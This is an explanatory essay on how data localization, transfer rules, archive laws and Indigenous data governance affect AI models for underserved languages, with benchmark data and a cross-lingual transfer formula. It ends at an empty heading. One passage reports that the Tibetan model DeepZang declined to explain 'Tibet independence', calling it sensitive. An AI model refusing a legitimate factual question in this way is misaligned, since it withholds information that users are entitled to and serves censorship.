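# Do data sovereignty rules help or harm the language communities that AI models serve badly?

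## Data sovereignty rules and the languages that AI models serve badly

Data sovereignty is the claim of a state, a people or a community to decide how others use data about it or made by it. Indigenous peoples in English-speaking countries began making this claim in the 1990s, and governments took up the idea later, when cloud computing moved their citizens' records onto foreign servers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make both claims matter more because they learn from huge amounts of text. Many governments now limit which data may leave the country, and some language communities set terms for anyone who wants to train AI on their words. People who work on these languages disagree about whether such limits help the speakers.

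If a radio station that broadcasts in a language with little writing online keeps its recordings from AI companies, the next models will learn the language from the little material on the web, and its speakers will keep getting worse answers than English speakers. Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), a white paper on languages such as Swahili and Burmese, identifies scarce data and poor data as the two crucial limits. In *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, Marivate (2026) describes African-language material that sits unused in physical archives or inaccessible digital formats. He calls this waste "language data flaring", a borrowed term that refers to the gas oil companies burn off at the well.

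Now suppose the station puts everything online for anyone to use. A company abroad can train a model on it, sell the product back to the speakers, and change or withdraw that product without asking them. Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024), several of whom work at Google, point out in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* that the organisations building these models have vast wealth and may employ few speakers of the languages concerned. Marivate similarly complains that outsiders ask communities for intensive labelling work and give them little money, credit or say over the result. He voices both grievances, which suggests that the two camps overlap. He also concedes that building shared ownership takes time and slows the growth of datasets. The disagreement is over whether control benefits speakers enough to justify the delay.

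### State control and community control

Data sovereignty, in its older political sense, means that a state's laws govern its people's data. Governments exercise it mainly through data localization, a legal duty to store or process data inside the country, and through transfer conditions, legal tests that data must pass before it leaves the country.

In the community sense, data sovereignty belongs to a people rather than a state. *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Carroll, Duarte and Liboiron, 2024) defines it as the right of Indigenous peoples to govern the collection, ownership and application of datasets created with or about them, their lands and their "non-human relations". The paper describes Indigenous peoples as rights-holders, with a standing that a company or charity consulted as a "stakeholder" lacks. It adds that any analysis that treats the settler state as the only sovereign over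 data pushes Indigenous nations aside. A national data law can do the same, even if it appears to strengthen sovereignty.

The best-known statement of the community sense of data sovereignty is the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019). CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Authority to control includes a right to free, prior and informed consent, which belongs to a people collectively and to its members individually. The definition of Indigenous data covers heritage embedded in languages and information that governments and institutions have collected about a people, so a state broadcaster's recordings of Māori speakers would probably count.

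CARE does not require communities to withhold their data. The principles oblige governments to support Indigenous nations in using and reusing data, and one clause calls for resources to generate new data grounded in Indigenous languages and worldviews. Under CARE, openness cannot be the only goal. The principles respond to FAIR (findable, accessible, interoperable, reusable), an earlier set of open-science principles that, in the alliance's view, ignores differences in power and historical context. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) describes communities torn between protecting their rights in data and supporting open data and machine learning. CARE does not settle that choice for them. The Native Nations Institute's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) presents the principles as high-level guidance, and they have no legal force of their own.

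The CARE principles cover Indigenous peoples, but many of the speakers whom AI models serve badly are not Indigenous. Bengali speakers in Bangladesh, where Bengali is the national language, can at least vote for the government that writes the data law, so the state may represent them tolerably well. But speakers of a minority language and their government can want opposite things.

New Zealand's government joined the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement whose e-commerce chapter protects the flow of data across borders, including data that Māori claimants wanted to guard. The Waitangi Tribunal (2021), which hears Māori claims under the country's founding treaty, found that the chapter put Māori interests at significant risk and that the government had breached that treaty by failing to protect them actively. It held that the government should not decide the issue alone. Watanabe (2026), in *The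 Waitangi Tribunal's Decision on the CPTPP Electronic Commerce Chapter*, reads the decision as recognising Māori interests that may justify storing data inside the country, but finds the need for particular storage rules "not entirely clear". The Tribunal recommended no remedy, largely because the government's position had shifted during the inquiry.

The Chinese state is building language technology for minorities on its own terms. *The Party's AI* (2025), a report from the Australian think tank ASPI, says that commercial Chinese models handle Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean poorly because the market is small, and that the state has funded the work instead. A national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing develops models in all four languages and collects the text, pictures and videos that people post in them. Its stated goal is a platform for "public-opinion prevention and control",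 which the speakers seem unlikely to agree to.

The Tibetan model DeepZang, launched in Lhasa in March 2026, raises the same problem. China Daily's *Tibetan large language model DeepZang unveiled in China* (2026) credits it with nearly 70 million entries of parallel text and over 30,500 hours of speech in three dialects. The International Campaign for Tibet, an advocacy group with an obvious stake, published translated exchanges in *Deepzang*. When asked in Tibetan what "Tibet independence" means, the app called the question sensitive and declined to answer. The group adds that China blocks the rival Tibetan tools of Monlam, a centre run by exiles in India. Some users complained about DeepZang's price and translation errors. Speakers inside Tibet may still have gained a more useful tool, but there is no sign that they gained any say in what it answers.

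### How a model gets its languages

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a mass of general, unlabelled text, much of it from the web. The amount of text matters most at this stage, and the largest collections run to trillions of tokens. This puts small languages at a disadvantage from the start. Smart and colleagues note that English supplied about 93% of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Some of the web text in smaller languages is also poor. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) describes sites full of machine-translation errors, some of them created by well-meaning people who could not check the result. Text from these sites then becomes training data for the next model.

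Developers can also add a language to an existing model by resuming its pretraining. *Tibetan Llama 2* (2025) describes doing this with an open model from Meta. The developers added Tibetan tokens to the model's vocabulary, continued its pretraining on a large body of raw Tibetan text, and built a second dataset for the next stage, fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, usually requests paired with good answers, and it teaches the model to follow instructions. It needs people who can write or translate well in the language. Next comes preference training, in which people, or another model standing in for them, compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Training then shifts the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes a project for the main language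 of Senegal that used separate data for instruction tuning and preference training. Human assessors also checked the quality of the translations and the reliability of the model that served as judge. Preference training needs the judgment of people who can tell when an answer is rude or wrong about local custom. Marivate writes that people with that skill are exceptionally scarce for many languages.

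The last piece, a safety filter or guard model, is usually separate from the model. It reads prompts and answers and labels them safe or unsafe. It learns from examples that people have labelled, which have to resemble what users type. The Singaporean filter in *LionGuard 2* (2025) did far better when trained on local comments than on public English datasets.

These differences affect how much a data rule can achieve. Web text collections are large, and companies have already copied much of that text, so a new law has little effect on what they already have. Collections of recordings, moderation records and expert judgments are smaller, and often a single organisation holds them and can refuse to share them. A community with no power over pretraining may therefore still have considerable power over the later stages and the filter.

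### How large the gap is now

The best models now answer school-type questions nearly as well in the other languages that researchers test as in English. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) covered twelve languages, using existing tests that professionals translated into Southeast Asian languages. Google's Gemini-3.7-Flash solved 99.2% of the mathematics problems in English and 96.4% in eight low-resource languages, meaning languages with little text or speech available for training, however many speakers they have. Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, solved 87.6% in English and 38.8% in the low-resource languages.

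The gap widens when a model has to complete tasks on a website. For *LowAgent*, Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026) built six working websites, including a shop, a railway booking system and a government services portal. They ran each site in English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic with the same code and underlying data. Web agents, which are models that follow links and fill in forms, attempted the same 450 text tasks in each language, with a limit of 30 or 40 steps per task. The table gives the success rate in English and the change in percentage points in the other languages for six of the eight models.

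| Model | English | Bengali | Hindi | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (closed) | 86.4% | −3.7 | −1.5 | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (closed) | 85.3% | −7.3 | −6.6 | −9.3 | −16.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna (closed) | 83.6% | −11.2 | −8.9 | −15.6 | −14.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (open) | 64.2% | −14.4 | −10.4 | −15.1 | −33.3 |
| Gemma3-27B (open) | 52.9% | −9.8 | −12.2 | −11.1 | −18.7 |
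| Llama-3.1-8B (open) | 40.9% | −16.0 | −11.6 | −12.7 | −34.5 |

Llama-3.1-8B completes about one Amharic task in sixteen. Performance drops more for GPT-6 Luna than for the older GPT-5.6 Luna in every language except Amharic, so a newer model does not guarantee a smaller gap. The closed models tested are small versions run at their lowest reasoning setting, so the figures probably overstate the gap for the strongest systems.

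*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they do not overstate it by much. The team, at Meta, tested seven agents, including full-size ones, on tasks in a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. Every agent did worse across ten other languages than in English. The gap ranged from 8.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 18.4 for a small Qwen model. The ten languages include Mandarin and Japanese, which both have plenty of text. Agent failures accounted for about 55% of the gap, faulty translation of the tasks for 35%, and grading errors for the rest.

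More training data seems to help. Monjur and colleagues trained two open models on a fifth of their text tasks, and both improved by around 5% on the rest. The gains were larger in the four other languages than in English, which the team takes as a sign that limited training data explains part of the gap. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the training and test tasks came from the same six websites and a model that starts near zero in Amharic has more room to improve.

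*M-GATE* (2026) tested translation on a hard set of sentences, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 out of 1 for Maltese and 0.64 for Quechua. Maltese has only about half a million speakers and Quechua has millions, but the European Union publishes its laws in Maltese, and that supply of text is the likeliest reason for the difference. Models are still improving quickly, as Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.41 for Fijian and the later Claude Fable 5 scored 0.62.

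Open models need more improvement. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), the best of them scored nearly 99% in the languages with the most text and 60 to 69% in those with the least, on a test where guessing earns 50%. The models also did worse after the later training stages than right after pretraining, and their scores fell more in languages with fewer resources. These results matter to the argument over control because a community that wants a model it can run and alter itself will usually have to start from an open one.

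All these tests cover languages that already have enough material for testing. According to Marivate, a major benchmark covers 64 of 2,144 African languages, and a regional model serves 20.

### Three outcomes, and no direct test

A data rule could change three things for these speakers. The first is capability, or how well a model understands, writes and works in their language. The second is filter accuracy, or how reliably a safety filter distinguishes harmful from harmless text in that language. The third is value fit, or how closely a model's judgments match those of the community's members.

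Improving one of these does not necessarily improve the others. DeepZang could write flawless Tibetan and still fail on value fit. Building a model domestically does not ensure that fit either. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) tested ten models tied to six countries and concluded that domestic origin alone does not guarantee substantial understanding of the country. Even an accurate filter can harm speakers if it is used to censor them. ASPI reports that Chinese platforms still recruit human censors who read Uyghur and Tibetan, and their automated systems miss much of what people write in those languages.

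No one appears to have measured what a national data rule does to any of the three. A clean test would compare two models that differ only in whether the rule applied to them, but companies do not publish the information needed to do this. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) faced this problem in explaining why OpenAI's and Google's models differed in Hausa and Fongbe, two West African languages, because neither company discloses how much of each language it trains on. Comparing models from before and after a law would also pick up every other change that developers made in the meantime.

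The closest evidence comes from *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025), in which Microsoft researchers compared AI use across 147 countries and economies, adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age. In countries where low-resource languages prevail, the share of people using AI was about 20% lower than those factors would predict. This is a rough measure of the language gap, but it cannot show whether data sovereignty rules widen or narrow it.

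Without a direct test, the effect of these rules has to be inferred from smaller findings. A rule matters only if developers respond to it by dropping a country's data, paying for it or moving their storage. If they drop the data, the training set loses text in the language. How much worse the model then becomes depends on cross-lingual transfer, the improvement in one language that comes from training on another. For control to help, whoever keeps the data has to collect more or better data, or win money and terms that open release would not bring, and someone has to turn the data into a model or filter that speakers use. Researchers can test some of these steps directly, for instance by deleting documents from a training set and training again. It is much harder to observe from outside how companies respond to a new law.

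## What national rules restrict, and how developers respond

The data laws of Kenya and India regulate information about people, state records and archive holdings rather than language itself. They cover a Swahili or Bhojpuri recording only if it falls into one of those categories. A short story on a website and a patient's description of her symptoms may both give a developer useful Swahili data, but very different rules apply to them.

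Rules on personal data are the most widespread. By 2024, 172 countries and autonomous regions restricted or complicated sending such data abroad, according to a count by the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf cited in Kässi and Lehdonvirta's *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (2026). Because that total mixes mild and severe regimes, the paper rates each country's main privacy law from 0 to 6. The United States, at 0, has no general rules on transfers. India, at 1, lets data leave freely but holds the exporter responsible for any misuse abroad. South Africa, at 2, lets exporters judge whether the destination protects the data. In Nigeria, at 3, a public authority certifies safe destinations, and transfers elsewhere need approved contracts or consent. The European Union is at 4 and Russia is at 5. China, at 6, requires the regulator's advance approval for every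 transfer.

### Four kinds of rule

Kenya's data localization rule is fairly loose in practice, though the statute makes it look strict. Section 50 of Kenya's *Data Protection Act* (2019) lets a minister require certain kinds of processing to take place only on servers in Kenya, either for the strategic interests of the state or to protect revenue. Kenya's *Data Protection (General) Regulations* (2022) list civil registration, elections, public finance, protected computer systems, early and basic education, and primary and secondary health care. But the *Guidance Note on Cross Border Data Transfer* (2026), from the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, lets organisations either process the data on a Kenyan server or keep at least one copy there. In the regulator's example, a hospital whose patient records sit on servers in another country complies by keeping an up-to-date copy in Kenya.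 The rule adds cost, but on its own it does not stop a foreign developer from receiving the data.

Localization rules elsewhere mostly concern other industries. *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025), by the OECD and the World Trade Organization, reports that 14% of localization measures directly target personal data. Most measures apply to banking and payments, telecommunications, cloud computing or the public sector.

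Transfer conditions affect far more language data. The Kenyan Act defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. An organisation may send such data abroad if it proves to the regulator that appropriate safeguards protect the data, if the person consents, or if the transfer is necessary for one of several listed reasons, such as carrying out a contract with the person. For transfers of sensitive personal data, the Act requires both consent and confirmed safeguards.

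Speech may well count as sensitive data. The Act treats biometric data as sensitive, and its definition of biometrics lists voice recognition. A plain recording probably does not qualify until someone processes it to characterise the voice, and it is unclear whether training a speech recogniser does that. But data that reveals a person's ethnic origin is also sensitive, and a recording in a minority language, labelled with the speaker's dialect and home district, arguably reveals it. On this reading, sending a recorded conversation out of Kenya requires more paperwork if it is in Luo than if it is in English.

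University researchers face fewer restrictions, because the Act exempts personal data that an organisation processes only for research, provided that the results do not identify anyone. But researchers must also take measures to prevent any other use of the records, so a university's speech collection would probably lose the exemption if a company trained a commercial product on it.

India's *Public Records Act, 1993* prohibits taking public records out of the country without the central government's approval, except for an official purpose. Offenders can go to prison for up to five years. The Act covers ministries and statutory bodies that the central government substantially controls or finances, and it counts material "produced by a computer" as a record. Ministries hold text that developers of translation systems would want, such as the same notice in several languages. Parliament was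 presumably thinking of paper and microfilm in 1993, and it is unclear whether a company takes a record out of India when its server abroad downloads a scan.

Archives and broadcasters set their own terms. Under Kenya's *Public Archives and Documentation Service Act*, the public may inspect and copy archives that are at least thirty years old, for a fee. Exporting them without a license from the director of the national archives is an offence, and each license must specify every record it covers. Those terms are workable for a historian who wants to borrow a box of letters, but probably not for a developer who wants 50,000 radio recordings. The Act covers records in any medium and every body established by an Act of Parliament, which appears to include the Kenya Broadcasting Corporation. It has no provisions on digital copies or AI training.

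In India, developers' access to speech data depends heavily on who owns the archive. AI4Bharat, a research group in Chennai, matched recordings of All India Radio news bulletins to their transcripts to build a speech collection called Shrutilipi. AIKosh, the Indian government's platform for AI data, offers the collection under a license that lets anyone, including foreign companies, use it with attribution. AI4Bharat lists 6,457 hours in 12 languages, including 1,620 in Hindi, 94 in Punjabi and 27 in Sanskrit. Opening the archive therefore added the most data for the languages that already had the most. AIKosh also holds Bhojpuri broadcasts from the state radio service, about 190 megabytes with monthly updates, but states no license for them, so a cautious developer could not be sure that training on them is allowed. The radio service's parent broadcaster has been drafting a policy to earn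 money from its archive while widening access, as Sultan (2025) reported in *Prasar Bharati to monetise TV, radio archives*.

### Which language data the rules reach

The table applies these Kenyan and Indian laws to five kinds of language data that developers use. The entries are interpretations, because none of the statutes mentions AI training.

| Kind of data | Localization (Kenya) | Transfer conditions (Kenya) | Public records (India) | Archive terms (Kenya) |
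|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | No | Barely: people made most of it public themselves | Barely: official pages are already online | No |
| Broadcast archives | No | Weakly: speakers are identifiable but spoke in public | Yes, if the broadcaster counts as a state-controlled body | Yes: export needs a license that lists each record |
| Speech recordings | Only from health care, schooling and the other listed services | Yes: consent, and safeguards too if the data is sensitive | Only if a state body made them | Only if an archive or public body holds them |
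| Chat logs | Only from the listed services | Yes, unless someone removes everything that identifies the user | Only from state services | Only from public bodies |
| Moderation records | Rarely | Yes, unless someone removes everything that identifies the user | Only from state bodies | Only from public bodies |

The table broadly supports the expectation that national rules barely restrict web text and mostly restrict speech, chat and moderation data. The Kenyan Act allows organisations to collect personal data indirectly if people have deliberately made it public. The Act also covers foreign companies that process data about people in Kenya, so the regulator could in principle pursue the operator of a web crawler. However, website owners who opt out of crawling are a more likely obstacle to collecting web text.

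Personal-data law hardly restricts broadcast archives, since the people on air knew they were speaking in public, but archive law can restrict them as tightly as anything in the table. Such restrictions matter a great deal for a language with little writing online, and India's and Kenya's rules steer the institutions that hold the archives toward different choices.

Consent is easier to get for new speech recordings than for old ones. A project that records people today can ask them to let their recordings be transferred and used for training, which adds little to the cost of recording. Older call-centre audio and oral-history tapes without such consent may contain thousands of hours of speech, but finding each speaker to ask permission could cost more than making new recordings.

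With chat logs and moderation records, it also matters who collected them. To give a foreign laboratory the logs of its Swahili customer-service chatbot, a Kenyan company has to find a legal basis, sign a contract with the laboratory and document the transfer. A foreign company that runs its own chatbot gets the conversations directly from its users. Storing them abroad still counts as a transfer, but the company can argue that the transfer is necessary to provide the service. The Act allows the company to train on the conversations only if that further use is compatible with the original purpose. A company with millions of users and a legal department can probably meet these conditions more easily than a small Kenyan firm can meet the requirements for sharing its logs. If so, transfer conditions do more to keep Kenyan data from universities, open-source groups and smaller developers than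 from the companies that already have the most data.

The largest administrative fine under the Kenyan Act is 5 million shillings (roughly $40,000) or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. That is negligible for a large foreign developer, though the regulator's power to suspend a company's transfers might worry it more.

### One language, several states

Swahili has speakers across East Africa, chiefly in Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Suppose a university in Nairobi and another in Dar es Salaam each record 500 hours of Swahili conversation. They want to combine the recordings and offer them to an American developer.

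Sending the Nairobi recordings to Dar es Salaam is a transfer under Kenyan law, and so is putting them in a shared folder on a cloud server outside Kenya. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner states that a country's ratification of the Malabo Convention, the African Union's data-protection treaty, does not bring automatic approval for transfers to that country. The universities therefore need a contract with safeguards, the speakers' consent, or both if the recordings count as sensitive. Sending the Tanzanian recordings to Nairobi would have to comply with Tanzanian law.

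The American developer then asks for the combined collection. If Dar es Salaam holds it, passing on the Kenyan half is an onward transfer, which the regulator allows only under strict conditions. Nairobi has to authorise the exact recipient, location, categories of data and purpose in writing. Dar es Salaam has to assess whether the developer and its country offer essentially equivalent protection, and it stays liable for whatever the developer does with the recordings. The developer has to accept the same obligations, including audits. The guidance also forbids onward transfers for the recipient's own purposes, including commercial exploitation and product improvement, so Dar es Salaam could not simply sell the Kenyan recordings.

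Transfer agreements must also provide for the return or deletion of the data when the agreements end. Removing what a model has learned from recordings is harder than deleting the recordings, and the guidance does not explain whether a developer would have to retrain the model.

The developer may well take only the Tanzanian half of the recordings if Tanzanian law makes that simpler. It would lose more than half the variety in the recordings, because people in Nairobi mix Swahili with English and with Sheng, a city slang, and a system trained only on speech from Dar es Salaam would probably misunderstand them. The universities could avoid the legal difficulty by having every speaker sign a form that names the developer and the use, but only if they know before recording who will want the data. Anonymising recordings is harder than anonymising text because the voice itself can identify a speaker.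 Training methods that leave each half on its owner's servers might avoid part of the problem.

Hausa has a similar difficulty because its speakers live mostly in two countries, Nigeria and Niger. Nigerian law, which is at level 3 on the Kässi and Lehdonvirta scale, allows easy data transfers only to countries that Nigeria's authority has certified. Smaller languages have more to lose, such as that of the Maasai communities in Kenya and Tanzania, where a data collection from one country may be too small to be much use without the other.

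### How developers respond

The best evidence concerns companies that move their computing into the country. Kässi and Lehdonvirta tracked data-centre openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. They used a language model to place each privacy law on the scale based on its text, and a human reviewer who separately classified 20 of the laws reached the same result on all of them. During those years, 71 countries adopted rules at level 4 or above, meaning at least as strict as the European Union's. The researchers compared openings in each of these countries before and after the change with openings in countries that had not yet tightened their rules or never did.

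Across the whole sample, tightening was followed by about 0.7 additional data centres a year, a rise of 21%, but the margin of error includes no effect. The clearest rise came in countries whose industries sell mostly to final consumers and so handle a lot of personal data. They gained about 1.3 data centres a year, a third more than before. Countries with large economies gained about one a year, on weaker evidence. Countries with small economies gained none, having opened an average of about one every 25 years before tightening.

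The researchers checked whether general enthusiasm for digital industry could explain the rise. They found no change in cryptocurrency mining centres, which benefit from similar industrial policies but hold no personal data. That makes the legal explanation more credible. The result for consumer-facing countries is somewhat fragile, because after a correction for testing several groups of countries, it holds only if the researchers cap the most extreme values in the data.

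Speakers of underrepresented languages often live in the countries where the study found no effect. A small Pacific or African state that copies the European Union's rules is unlikely to attract data centres by doing so. Where data centres do follow, they may hold bank records and shopping histories, and the study does not show that anyone used the centres to train a model in a local language. Kässi and Lehdonvirta also present a theoretical model in which stricter rules raise the local share of computing but reduce the total, because local computing costs more.

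Other developers pay for new data. Google funds Project Vaani, in which an Indian research institute is gathering speech and text from about a million people in all 773 of India's districts. Project Vaani's *Capturing the language landscape for an inclusive digital India* says everything will be released openly. A company facing a strict transfer rule could do the same, since people who agree to be recorded can also agree to the transfer. But India's transfer rules are loose, and Google evidently paid because the recordings did not exist. IANS's *Data key to take language AI to every citizen* (2026) quotes Amitabh Nag, who heads the government's language-technology programme, Bhashini, as saying that the smaller languages had no digital data, so his staff began by taking pictures into the field and recording people describing them. State governments now run their own campaigns, including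 one in Goa to collect Konkani. Languages at this stage have very little data for an export rule to restrict.

Kernel's *Our Languages, Our Data* reports that Prasanta, a speech researcher at the Indian Institute of Science, would have to pay thousands of euros for an Indian-language dataset from some agencies abroad. He strongly opposes "colonising data", and he responded by joining a Gates Foundation project that requires open release of the recordings. Keeping Indian data in India would not have helped him, because he could not get enough of it at home either. India's government is now looking for a compromise between restricting data and releasing it openly, and Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026) covers its new handbook on data sharing.

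Evidence is hardest to find on how often developers do without a country's data. The nearest is a study by Sun and Trefler, summarised in the OECD/WTO report. Adopting AI raised a product's number of foreign users about tenfold, but the effect was only half as large where the users' country had strong restrictions on data flows. Companies may have offered those users a worse product or made less effort to reach them, but the summary does not show which. It also does not break the users down by language.

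### Estimates for the wider economy

*Trade in Data* (2026), a working paper from ETH Zurich, uses a purely theoretical model to examine whether countries as a whole gain from letting data out. In the model, multinational companies use data from many countries to improve their products everywhere. When a country allows its data to leave, consumers get better products at lower prices, but fewer competing products survive, and the loss of variety can outweigh the gain. Consumers abroad also get better products and less choice, so governments acting alone may allow more data to leave than would be best for the world, even when they restrict exports to protect privacy.

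For a language community, less variety could mean one strong foreign model instead of several weaker local ones. Whether that is a loss depends on how well the foreign model serves the community, and the theory does not include language.

The OECD/WTO report simulates the world economy under different data rules. If every country fully blocked its data from leaving, global GDP would fall by 4.5%. If every country abolished its rules, global GDP would still fall by nearly 1%, because people and companies would trust foreign firms less. The best result came from open regimes with safeguards, which would raise global GDP by 1.77% and GDP in low- and lower-middle-income economies by more than 4%.

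In these simulations, localization costs little as long as data may also leave the country. If every country required local storage without banning transfers, global GDP would fall by less than 0.1%. Also banning transfers in just finance, telecommunications and information services would raise the loss to 0.5%. Kenya's rule, which a company can satisfy by keeping a local copy, is closer to the less costly scenario. Low-income economies would nonetheless gain over 1% of GDP from removing existing localization measures. The report presents its scenarios as hypothetical and cautions against reading them as precise measurements.

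Trust may matter for language data too. People might be more willing to record themselves if a law protected the recordings, so a country with good safeguards could end up with more data to share. This is a guess that the simulations do not test. The simulations, the ETH theory and the study of data centres also do not measure how well any product works in any language.

### The African debate of 2026

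This year, African governments have argued mostly about where data should be stored. In April, ministers and technology executives met in Tangier during a conference of the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa. According to allAfrica's *Africa Pushes for Data Sovereignty and Digital Independence* (2026), participants wanted Africans to store, process and govern African data on the continent, so that the income from it stays there. They called for "AI factories", large centres that would store data and train models locally. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, warned that imported models risk entrenching systems that do not capture African languages and contexts.

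Supporters of control have a reasonable economic argument. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but generates less than 1% of its data, and an industry that does not exist yet may need a protected supply of data to get started. Adil El Youssefi, who runs Africa Data Centres, told the meeting that the continent needs ten times its present capacity, some of which his company would presumably build. Participants conceded that reliable energy and long-term finance are scarce. Not all of them wanted to stop data from crossing borders. Mozambique's communications minister, Américo Muchanga, described the task as deciding which data stays and which data governments can share.

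Critics reply that a server's location matters less than its owner. Moloto (2026), in *The illusion of African AI sovereignty*, writes that foreign vendors provide 80 to 90% of Africa's cloud services, drawing on work by Geci Karuri-Sebina, a governance scholar in Johannesburg. In this view, African states mistake consuming digital services for sovereignty. Kenya's localization rule, for example, requires a server in Kenya but sets no condition on who owns it, so an American cloud company could comply with servers in Nairobi. Kenyan inspectors could then reach the machines, which has some value, but the company would still set the prices and decide which services to offer.

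The critics are right that local storage alone changes little, at least for languages. Kenya's list of localized services includes hospitals, schools and election offices but no broadcasters or publishers, so even perfect compliance would leave most usable Swahili data where it is now. Fixing the problem Thigo describes with imported models would take people to collect and label data, and money to pay them. Of the countries discussed here, India has done the most to fund that work, and its transfer rules are among the mildest. But India is also far larger than most African states and has more money to spend, so the comparison does not prove that mild rules helped.

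A proposal from Tangier for "data embassies" might help languages that cross borders. A data embassy is shared infrastructure where a country can store data abroad while keeping sovereignty over it. Small states could use one to split the cost of a data centre, and Kenya and Tanzania could keep both halves of a Swahili collection in the same place. They would still have to agree on who may train on the whole collection. The Kenyan regulator's guidance already provides for reciprocal data-protection agreements with other countries.

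## How text in other languages makes up for missing text

If a new archive law kept half of a language's usable text out of a large model's training data, the model would probably lose much less than half of its ability in that language, because it can use what it learned from text in other languages (cross-lingual transfer). For example, a model trained on thousands of English pages about malaria needs less Swahili text on the disease to answer a question about it in Swahili.

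The largest public study of transfer between languages is *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025). The team, from Google and three American universities, did 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The training text came from MADLAD-400, a cleaned web collection in more than 400 languages, and the tests covered 48 of them. For 38 languages, the team also estimated how much training on text in each one helps or hinders a model in each of the others.

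### A formula for borrowed text

The researchers measured quality by loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. They fitted this formula to their results:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The middle term shrinks as the number of parameters, N, grows. The last one, the data term, shrinks as the effective amount of text, D_eff, grows. Fitting the formula to the training runs gives the constants A, B, α and β. The overall shape comes from earlier work on English, and the main novelty is in how the team calculates D_eff:

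$$D_{\text{eff}} = S(D_{\text{own}}) + \sum_i \tau_i \, S(D_i) + \tau_{\text{other}} \, S(D_{\text{other}})$$

Text in the target language counts in full. Text in each of a few selected languages (the team used three) has its own weight, τ, and text in all remaining languages shares a single weight. A weight of 0.01 means that 100 tokens of the other language help as much as one token of the target language.

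S discounts repeated text. Developers who have little text show it to the model many times. The first pass counts in full and later passes count for less and less, so even endless repetition adds only a fixed multiple of the original text. If that multiple were one, a billion tokens could never count as more than two billion. Withholding text lowers this limit in proportion, so developers cannot replace the missing text by repeating the rest.

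The team tested the formula on mixtures of languages that they had not used to fit it. The full version explained about 82% of the variation in loss, while a version that lumped all the other languages together explained 66%, so it evidently matters which other languages a model learns. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, by He, Benhaim and colleagues, had proposed that the loss for a language family depends only on that family's share of the training mix. If so, adding English text would not make up for missing Swahili text. Their law explained about 70% of the variation in the same test, so the evidence favours ATLAS, but not overwhelmingly.

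### What happens if half the text disappears

A language might have 1 billion tokens of its own and gain the equivalent of 3 billion more through transfer. These figures are illustrative, as is the β of 0.3 used here. Withholding half of the language's own text cuts D_eff from 4 billion to 3.5 billion, which raises the data term by a factor of (4/3.5)^0.3, or about 4%. With no transfer, the same cut reduces D_eff from 1 billion to 0.5 billion and raises the data term by a factor of 2^0.3, or about 23%.

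The next table repeats the calculation for other amounts of transfer and for a lower β.

| Transfer adds the equivalent of | D_eff before and after | Rise in data term, β = 0.3 | Rise in data term, β = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 → 0.5 billion | 23% | 13% |
| 1 billion tokens | 2 → 1.5 billion | 9% | 5% |
| 3 billion tokens | 4 → 3.5 billion | 4% | 2% |
| 9 billion tokens | 10 → 9.5 billion | 1.6% | 0.9% |

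Both values of β are realistic for a small language. For Swahili, ATLAS reports 0.26 to 0.30 from models trained on Swahili alone and 0.18 from models trained on hundreds of languages. An extra 3 billion tokens from transfer is also plausible. MADLAD-400 holds 2.8 trillion tokens of English and 770 million of Swahili, so if each English token counted as a thousandth of a Swahili token, the English would add the equivalent of nearly 3 billion Swahili tokens.

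For a small language, the data term is the larger part of the loss. With the team's Swahili constants, a 2-billion-parameter model that reads the 770 million tokens once has a model-size term of about 0.24 and a data term of about 1.21. The same fit sets E to zero for Swahili, which would mean that a large enough model could predict Swahili perfectly. That cannot be right, so the constants for small languages are probably rough.

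The formula is unreliable for a total ban. In the 3-billion case, it predicts that removing all of the language's text would raise the data term by only 9%, yet a model trained without any text in the language could hardly write it. The formula treats borrowed and native tokens as interchangeable, which is reasonable only while a fair amount of native text remains. A 4% rise in the data term also doesn't correspond neatly to anything a user would notice, so removal experiments are a better guide to the practical effect.

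Transfer also grows with model size. Pairs of languages that interfered with each other in the team's small models interfered much less in the larger ones. The companies that data sovereignty rules target train the largest models, so they can rely most on text in other languages. A university that trains a small model for local use depends more on native text, so a rule that kept native text from everyone could hurt the university more than the companies.

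### Who gains from transfer

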